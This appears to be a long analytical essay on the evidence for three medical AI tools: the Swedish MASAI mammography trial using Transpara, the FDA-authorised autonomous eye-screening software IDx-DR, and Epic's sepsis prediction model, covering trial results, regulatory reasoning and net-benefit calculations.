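*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2 percent scored 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

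For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to read the scan themselves before turning on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. They were also told to recall the women with the highest 1 percent of scores, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
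| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. This is much better evidence than anyone had for CAD in 1998, because the trial randomly assigned ordinary screening participants to one kind of reading or the other, and the radiologists were doing their normal work.

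The trial also deliberately used automation bias. Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make radiologists less inclined to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them look harder. The radiologists still used their own judgment on high scores, recalling only 38.9 percent of the women with the top 1 percent of scores. It is harder to tell whether low scores made them too relaxed, because a cancer that scores 4 gets only one reader, who has already seen the reassuring score.

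The gain in cancer detection grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim result for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of roughly 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without among the remaining 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more, but a change of this size could also easily be due to chance.

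### Interval cancers and "non-inferior"

A screening method that finds more cancers is not necessarily better, because some of the extra ones might never have done any harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after a clear scan, and others were visible on the scan but the radiologist missed them. If the extra cancers a method finds are all harmless, this rate will not change.

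Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. They had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin.

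"Non-inferior" here means that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be more than a fifth worse. It doesn't mean that the two methods are equal or that AI prevents interval cancers, since the 12 percent drop could easily be due to chance. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would add about three interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. Whether that would be acceptable in return for halving radiologists' work is a value judgment, and choosing a 20 percent margin already involved making one.

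The trial also passed only narrowly. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and two more in the AI group would have taken the upper limit past 1.20. If both groups had had 93, the limit would have been about 1.33, so a trial of this size could pass the test only if the AI group did better. Failing would have left safety unproven without proving harm, but the close result shows how much uncertainty remains after screening 100,000 women.

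Other results favour AI, though the numbers are small. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59).

### The 65 extra cancers

Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, can inflate what looks like the trial's strongest evidence that AI is better, its higher sensitivity. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless tumours raises the figure. Women with these tumours are exposed to surgery, drugs and worry for nothing.

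The AI group had about 420 cancers found at or between screenings, and the other group had about 355. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumours, and chance alone would produce a gap of 65 about one time in 50. More likely, AI led radiologists to find some cancers that the usual method would have found at a later screening, some that never needed to be found, or both.

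Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. The extra cancers included 21 in situ cancers in the milk ducts, 12 of them high-grade, and 21 invasive cancers of the more aggressive types. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, concludes that the pattern suggests real benefit more than overdiagnosis.

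The panel may be right, but some of the results suggest otherwise. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the slowest-growing kind (100 versus 67). The two groups had about the same number of women with cancer at stage 2 or above (73 and 76). If AI is finding dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at its next screening. Checking this would do more to settle the question than measuring sensitivity again.

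Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported reading prevents deaths. Interval cancers are a surrogate outcome, though a good one. So few women in a trial of this size will die of breast cancer that a difference in deaths would take many years to appear, if it appeared at all.

The trial also provides little evidence on how the gains differ between groups of women. It did not record ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect it, although up to 35 percent of the people eligible had an immigrant background. False alarms were more common with AI among women aged 60 and over, so they must have been slightly less common among younger women, since the totals with and without AI were nearly equal. Radiologists using AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that is often hard to see on a mammogram, though that difference may well be due to chance.

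All the women were scanned on one make of machine, and one version of one program scored the scans. Updates to the program can change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 percent of the earlier scans of women who later had interval cancers. Under the Swedish procedure, only one reader would check the other 55 percent or so of those scans.

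### One American reader, two Swedish ones

About a week after the MASAI results, the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.* that it was time to use AI on every mammogram. Elmore, who co-leads PRISM, an American trial of AI in mammography, replied in the comments that Swedish and American screening differ too much for the results to transfer directly. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each scan, recall many more women and often use tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

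The saving in labour does not carry over to most American clinics. MASAI cut the work by removing the second reader from 93 percent of scans, and most American clinics have no second reader. Copying the Swedish procedure exactly would increase their workload, because the riskiest scans would get an extra reading. American rules are also an obstacle, because under the FDA's regulation for computer-aided detection devices, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, devices of this class are not intended for triage, meaning the sorting of scans by urgency or risk.

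The gain in detection is more likely to carry over to American radiologists working alone, but a good result in a trial against two readers does not prove that it will. A supporter can argue that one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it, and that two do better than one, so AI should help a radiologist working alone. The same reasoning would have favoured the older technology, CAD. In an English trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. The recall rate was only slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9 percent compared with 3.4 percent. Lehman's study of American clinics nevertheless found no gain from CAD.

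There are reasons to expect AI to do better than CAD did. In Sweden's MASAI trial, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers than two readers did, whereas CAD only matched two readers. Transpara also marks nothing on most scans, so radiologists have fewer false marks to dismiss. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the AI-STREAM study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. This 14 percent gain is about half of Sweden's.

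The effect on false alarms is the larger unknown. Radiologists recalled about 2 percent of women in MASAI and about 9 percent in Lehman's American study. American radiologists have more false alarms to avoid, so AI could help them more. But missing a cancer can also bring them a lawsuit, so they may find a computer's warning hard to ignore.

Newer software has not closed the gap between laboratory and clinic. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises the evidence using a score for how well a reader tells scans with cancer from scans without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In reader studies on ordinary digital mammograms, AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. On consecutive scans from real screening programmes, the two performed about the same. American regulators still accept reader studies as evidence that a device improves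 radiologists' performance. About 46 AI products for breast imaging were on sale in the United States by January 2025, according to slides from the National Academies.

### National decisions in 2026

Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Their choice is easier to defend than the American adoption of CAD, because randomised evidence exists and the two-reader baseline may not last. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now recommend screening more age groups, which will add to the workload in Germany, where there are already too few radiologists. If the alternative to AI is longer waits or a single reader, MASAI's comparison with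 two readers understates the benefit.

England has decided to run its own trial first. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that the £10 million study began on 23 November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The National Health Service had started recruiting by 4 December (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The study is testing whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). In MASAI, by contrast, a second radiologist still read the riskiest scans.

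English researchers found in 2008 that one reader with CAD could match two, but in 2026 England still had two people read each scan. Because of this caution, England paid for second readers for eighteen more years, but it also avoided using a technology that brought women no measurable benefit in American clinics. If the new trial divides its participants evenly and interval cancers are as common as in MASAI, it could estimate the ratio of the two methods' interval cancer rates to within about 12 percent, whereas MASAI's estimate could be off by about a third.

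## The eye-screening system authorised without a doctor's reading

In April 2018, the FDA allowed the company IDx to sell software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without any specialist looking at them, whereas a radiologist still read every scan in Sweden's breast-screening trial. The software, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

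Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Early treatment works best, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the schedule.

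IDx-DR moves the test to the primary care clinics where people already go for their diabetes. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), the software returns a result within minutes. If it reports "more than mild" retinopathy, the patient should see a specialist. Otherwise, it advises another test in a year.

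### The FDA's argument

IDx applied through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that pose a low to moderate risk. The FDA asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, given a set of "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. Its reasoning appears in the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*:

1. Finding diabetic retinopathy early can prevent serious loss of sight.
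2. IDx-DR could give more people with diabetes access to screening.
3. It misses few cases, and later tests or the patient's annual eye examination will catch some of those. A false alarm only sends someone to an examination they should have every year anyway.
4. The special controls will hold down the remaining risks.
5. Therefore, "the probable benefits of the IDx-DR outweigh the probable risks", and IDx may sell it.

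The fourth premise is the safeguard condition, and here it is law. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists six special controls:

- documentation of the software, including a hazard analysis and a plan for cybersecurity
- clinical evidence of its accuracy under the expected conditions of use
- a training programme for the people who take the photographs
- tests of how well that training works
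- a protocol that defines how large a technical change could affect safety or effectiveness
- a label with instructions, trial results and warnings, including that it is critical to advise patients to get follow-up care

The second and third premises are in tension because the benefit comes mostly from people who skip their eye examinations, while the reassurance about missed cases relies partly on people who attend them. The patients who gain most from the software are therefore the least likely to have a doctor catch its mistakes. Malvina Eydelman, who ran the FDA's division for eye devices, said that about half of people with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year (Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*).

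The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so next year's test could catch a case missed this year. But when IDx tested 24 people ten times each, 23 got the same result every time. If the software misses someone this year, it will probably miss them again next year unless the disease has got worse.

The system is best at detecting more severe disease. In the main trial it flagged everyone whose retinopathy was worse than the lowest grade counted as more than mild. It was weaker on swelling at the centre of the retina, which can occur at any stage, and missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed it.

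### The trial in ten clinics

In 2017, IDx tested the software at ten American primary care clinics on 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images, which three expert readers graded without knowing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, was the lead author, but outside firms managed the data and kept the results from IDx until the end.

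Both the experts and the software produced a result for 819 people:

| Experts' grading | Software flagged | Software did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software detected the disease in 87.4 percent of people who had it and correctly ruled it out in 89.5 percent of those who did not. Corrected for the trial's deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, the figures were 87.2 and 90.7 percent.

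The preset targets were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both, but the 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test only required them to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, and the results did so comfortably.

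The software could not read the photographs of 33 (about 4 percent) of the 852 people whom the experts had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease, so a clinic takes a large risk if it ignores an unreadable result. The label tells clinics to retest or refer these patients.

Black participants made up 28 percent of the people in the analysis and 47 percent of the 73 who were left out. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between Black and other participants only about once in 1,000 times, though Abràmoff and colleagues describe the difference by race as not significant. The experts' grading was missing in 40 of the 73 cases, so the software did not necessarily cause the gap. Among the people in the analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues found no difference in accuracy by race.

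### When the alternative is no examination

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, roughly the share in the trial before the extra recruitment. At the trial's rates, the software would flag 175 of them, plus 84 people who don't have it. An eye doctor who never missed a case would find all 200 if everyone came, which is more than the software, but only 100 if half of the patients came.

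The software treats nobody, so the patients it flags still have to see a doctor. The table shows how many of them must go for the software to match an ordinary referral:

| Patients who would see an eye doctor anyway | Cases the doctor finds | Flagged patients who must attend to match this |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 91% |
| 50% | 100 | 57% |
| 20% | 40 | 23% |

These figures overstate the doctor's performance. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. A clinic can also get better results than the table shows by offering the software only to people who have skipped their examination, because each one who attends is then an additional person screened.

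People who used to see an eye doctor might stop going after a negative result. They would then lose the check for glaucoma and other diseases that IDx-DR is not designed to detect. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them.

Clinics can also take the same photographs and send them to a human reader. The insurer Triple-S describes a randomised trial of this approach in which 95 percent of patients completed screening, compared with 44 percent under the usual arrangements. Much of the benefit credited to the AI therefore comes from putting a camera in the clinic. The software adds an immediate result that doesn't require a trained reader.

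### Do more patients get examined and treated?

The best evidence on attendance comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those who received a referral and some education. The FDA had not cleared the software for patients this young.

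The 100 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI group had the test during a clinic visit. Of the 25 patients whom the software flagged, 16 (64 percent) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 percent of the control group, but the 22 percent is a share of all the controls, few of whom would have had the disease. In absolute numbers, 18 controls saw an eye doctor, compared with the 16 flagged patients in the AI group.

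The AI did better at choosing who should go. None of the 18 controls who went had diabetic eye disease. A retina specialist's review of the AI group's images gave an estimated sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 78.9 percent, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. About 10 of the controls probably had undetected disease too.

Results from ordinary clinics are similar. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined six studies of different systems and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a follow-up appointment after AI screening. They rate the evidence as low-certainty, partly because some clinics also sent reminders or made scheduling calls. A Rwandan trial isolated the effect of speed by screening every patient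 with AI and varying when they learned their result. Of the patients who learned it immediately, 51.5 percent attended a follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited several days.

One of the six studies covered Stanford's use of IDx-DR. Follow-up within 90 days rose from 12.0 to 35.5 percent, counting only visits to the university's own eye institute. But 35 percent of images were unreadable, whereas 4 percent of participants in the FDA trial had unreadable images. Stanford did not use eye drops to widen patients' pupils, which nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had needed. The trial's accuracy figures therefore depend on the unstated condition that clinics will take the time to use the drops.

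At Johns Hopkins, yearly testing for diabetic eye disease rose 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that didn't, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, which covered more than 17,000 adults between 2019 and 2021. Testing of Black patients rose 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell 0.6 points at the others. The clinics weren't chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care in those years, but the effect favoured Black patients, who had been less likely to get tested.

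In a later Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 referred patients, use of the AI was associated with more specialist visits by African Americans. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) call the analysis exploratory in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*.

None of these studies measured whether patients kept their sight. Attendance is a reasonable surrogate outcome because early treatment is known to work. England's national programme, which uses human graders and screens about 83 percent of the people it invites, offers indirect evidence. By 2009–10, some six years after it began, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. That programme also arranges follow-up after a positive result, so its success does not automatically carry over to a camera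 in an American clinic.

### Few clinics use it

The software has examined few Americans, whatever its benefit per patient. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records for nearly five million people with diabetes, of whom fewer than one in 1,000 had an AI eye examination from any authorised system between 2021 and 2023. The rate rose only from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients a year, while the use of remote imaging with human readers nearly tripled. More than 80 percent of the patients examined by AI lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of patients who had other kinds of imaging. The records are not a national sample, however, and according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

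Low payment is one likely reason for the slow uptake. AI eye examinations got their own billing code in 2021, but Medicare left the price to its regional contractors. Several paid $54.51 and at least one paid less, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*. One group of California clinics did about 700 AI eye examinations in a year (Harvard Public Health). At $54.51 each, those would bring in about $38,000 to cover the camera, software and staff. The manufacturer has since tested a cheaper handheld version that needs only one photograph per eye.

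### What the FDA enforces and what it leaves to clinics

The FDA enforced most of its special controls before the first sale. IDx had to run the trial, write the training programme and print the warnings, whereas some hospital prediction software reaches patients with no such review. The control on changes still applies, so IDx must return to the agency before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. When the FDA cleared a modified version in 2021, the company relied on the original trial, arguing that the changes did not affect clinical performance (Innolitics).

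The FDA did not require independent testing after release. A comparison of seven retinopathy algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, described in Retinal Physician, shows why such testing is needed. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. The researchers kept the products anonymous, so a clinic cannot use the results to choose one.

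Everything after the result is up to the clinic. Staff have to retest or refer patients with unreadable photographs, book the specialist and call patients back in a year. The regulation requires a warning about follow-up care, but the special controls don't require anyone to count how many flagged patients see a doctor. The main American quality measure for diabetic eye care rewards clinics for completed examinations, so a clinic can score well even if its flagged patients never get treatment.

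A defender of the FDA could reply that the agency regulates devices and has little say over how doctors run their clinics. Making clinics track every referral would also raise the cost of a test that few of them offer, and patients who went without it as a result would be worse off. These are fair objections to requiring clinics to collect the figures, but they are weaker against asking the manufacturer or insurers to collect them from a sample of clinics, since insurers already pay for both the test and the specialist visit.

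Researchers in San Diego County are running a randomised trial at two community clinics for patients who have gone at least 11 months without screening. The trial compares AI testing during a routine visit with the usual referral. It is designed to measure whether the AI finds more disease and whether more patients follow through on their referrals, according to Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics*.

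## The Epic sepsis alert

IDx had to run a trial before the FDA would authorize its eye-screening software through the De Novo route. Epic Systems did not have to run one before it released a sepsis warning model in 2018. Sepsis is a reaction to infection severe enough to damage the patient's organs. Epic makes the electronic record software that 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems use, and its customers could download the model and have Epic's staff install it. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The FDA had not reviewed the model, and no independent researchers had published a test of its accuracy.

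The model takes about 50 items from a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and past visits. Every 15 minutes it combines them into a risk score, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. The argument for using it runs:

1. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and each hour without treatment raises the risk of death by about 4 percent.
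2. Clinicians with several patients to look after can miss the early signs.
3. The model finds more patients with sepsis than older methods do, with fewer alerts.
4. A clinician decides what to do about each alert, and each hospital sets its own threshold.
5. Therefore, hospitals should turn the model on.

The baseline in the third premise is SIRS, a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. According to Epic's own analysis, the model found about 10 percent more patients with sepsis than SIRS did while alerting for 27 percent fewer patients, its director of nursing informatics told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. But doctors and nurses also recognise sepsis without a checklist, so the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the alert arrives before a clinician has acted. The risk falls on patients who get needless tests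 and antibiotics, patients whose nurse is busy with someone else's false alarm, and patients with sepsis whose low score reassures the staff.

Epic had developed and checked the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic (2019) also cited results from customers, reporting that Lee Health in Florida had reduced sepsis mortality by 20 percent since 2015 by treating patients sooner with the model's help. That figure has no comparison group and is measured from three years before the model's general release, so other improvements in care may account for some of the reduction.

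### The test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The researchers counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, the hospital's chosen threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range.

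| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but only 33 percent of those with sepsis. Its precision, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis, was 12 percent.

Those figures depend on the threshold, but a measure called discrimination does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

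The false alarms take up staff time. A clinician who checked every flagged patient once would examine about eight for each one who had sepsis during the stay. A clinician who rechecked patients each time the score passed 6, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, would examine 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

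### When an alert is worth having

A poor model can still do more good than harm, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than examining a healthy patient. Decision-curve analysis quantifies this trade-off. It starts with a threshold t, the lowest probability of sepsis at which a clinician thinks an examination is worthwhile.

At a risk of exactly t, examining the patient and leaving the patient alone are equally good choices. The expected benefit, t × (value of examining someone with sepsis), must then equal the expected cost, (1 − t) × (cost of examining someone without it). Rearranging this gives the cost of a false alarm as t/(1 − t) of the value of a true one. For someone who would act at a 10 percent risk, nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The net benefit per stay is therefore

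net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of stays. This is a version of the arithmetic behind any net-benefit argument, with everything expressed in correctly flagged cases of sepsis.

At t = 10 percent, the Michigan counts give 843 − 6,128/9, or about 162 cases, which is 4.2 for every 1,000 stays. Alerting for everybody would find all 2,552 cases but cause 35,903 false alarms, for a net loss of 37.4 per 1,000. Alerting for no one scores zero by definition. Calculations for other values of t, again per 1,000 stays, give:

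| Risk at which acting is worthwhile (t) | Epic's alert | Alert for everyone | Alert for no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 8% | 8.1 | −14.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

The alert does better than both alternatives only when t is between 5.4 and 12.1 percent. Both limits come from the table of counts. Flagged patients had a 12.1 percent chance of sepsis (843 of 6,971), so a clinician who would act only at a higher risk should ignore the alert. Unflagged patients had a 5.4 percent chance (1,709 of 31,484), so a clinician who would act at a lower risk should examine them too.

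The right value of t depends on what acting involves. A nurse might reasonably take a quick look at someone with a 3 percent risk, but few doctors would start strong antibiotics at that risk. The method also assumes that t fully accounts for the staff time that acting takes. A ward that cannot examine everyone might sensibly use the alert to choose whom to see first, even if its staff would prefer to see everyone.

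### Counting only the cases that clinicians missed

The sum above credits the alert with all 843 patients with sepsis it flagged. But 660 of them received timely antibiotics anyway, either before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The alert could have made the largest difference for the other 183.

Those 183 are 7 percent of all patients with sepsis, not 7 percent of the patients whom clinicians had missed, as news reports often said. About 40 percent of the 1,709 unflagged patients, or about 680 people, also went without timely antibiotics. Clinicians therefore missed about 865 cases. The model flagged 21 percent of those, compared with 39 percent of the patients whom clinicians treated promptly, who had less need of an alert.

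If only cases that clinicians missed count as successes, the alert has 183 true positives and 6,788 false ones. At t = 10 percent, its net benefit falls from 4.2 to −14.9 per 1,000 stays. It does better than no alerts only if t is below 2.6 percent, and better than alerting for everyone only if t is above 2.2 percent. Few hospitals are likely to have a threshold in that narrow range.

This second calculation somewhat underrates the model. It counts an alert for a patient already on antibiotics as a full false alarm, though a clinician could dismiss it at a glance. If such alerts are counted as harmless, the upper limit rises to 2.9 percent. The calculation also counts no benefit from speeding up treatment that would have come within three hours, though an hour may matter. The fair figure lies between the two calculations, depending on how often the alert came before the clinician suspected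 sepsis.

### Epic's reply

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would use a higher one to get fewer false alarms. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also made a net-benefit argument by saying that live use of the model at Michigan would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have overlooked.

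The 183 patients are a potential benefit, and some hospitals might think the work worthwhile to find one missed case for every 38 flagged patients. But the claim includes only the benefit, which a higher threshold would probably shrink. EHRIntelligence describes research in *JAMA Network Open* which found that clinicians had typically acted on a suspicion of infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached higher thresholds. At scores of 8 to 10, the model could have identified only 12.9 to 19.7 percent of patients early enough to matter. Raising the threshold therefore cuts false alarms partly by delaying the alert until the illness is obvious.

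Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and ignored two published studies of the model, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But Singh objected that hospitals bill differently, and that a model built this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognise and when they recognise them.

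Later work supports this objection. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model's accuracy was no better than chance when researchers limited it to information from before any tests or treatment for sepsis. Accuracy over a whole hospital stay is a misleading surrogate outcome because a score that rises after the doctor has acted counts as a success without helping anyone.

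*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a 2023 study in which Epic's model missed a larger share of cases than SIRS and gave later warnings, although it was more accurate than other tools at higher thresholds.

The best evidence for Epic's alert comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that serves many poor patients. Its researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to two groups, and staff saw the model's warnings for only one of them. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the analysis covered 285 patients in the warning group and 313 in the other. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and MetroHealth stopped the trial early to turn the warnings on for everyone.

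The MetroHealth trial randomised actual treatment, so it is stronger evidence than a calculation from old records. But it stopped early, and trials that do so tend to overstate effects. Its 598 patients were also too few to measure a difference in deaths precisely. MetroHealth had first tested the model on its own patients, and its pharmacists and doctors worked together on the alerts. The result therefore applies to the alert combined with these measures, and hospitals that skipped them had no reason to expect the same gain.

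Results elsewhere varied widely. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan) reported that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a precision of 7.6 percent in two county emergency departments in Houston, where half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

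### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of one weighted formula, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. It also defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage, instead of billing codes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

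Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They ran the old version silently alongside it. The new version did better at every site, with discrimination ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The last column of the table below applies the decision-curve test to their results.

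| Health system | Score needed | Discrimination | Precision | Alert beats both alternatives when t is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 2 to 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 3 to 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.5 to 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 1 to 20% |

These ranges are much wider than the old model's 5 to 12 percent at Michigan, though the 2021 study used a different definition of sepsis. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with discrimination of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers discarded every score that came after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which rises in sepsis. When the model was right, its typical lead over the clinician ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Epic's revision therefore fixed much of what made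 the first version look useless as an early warning.

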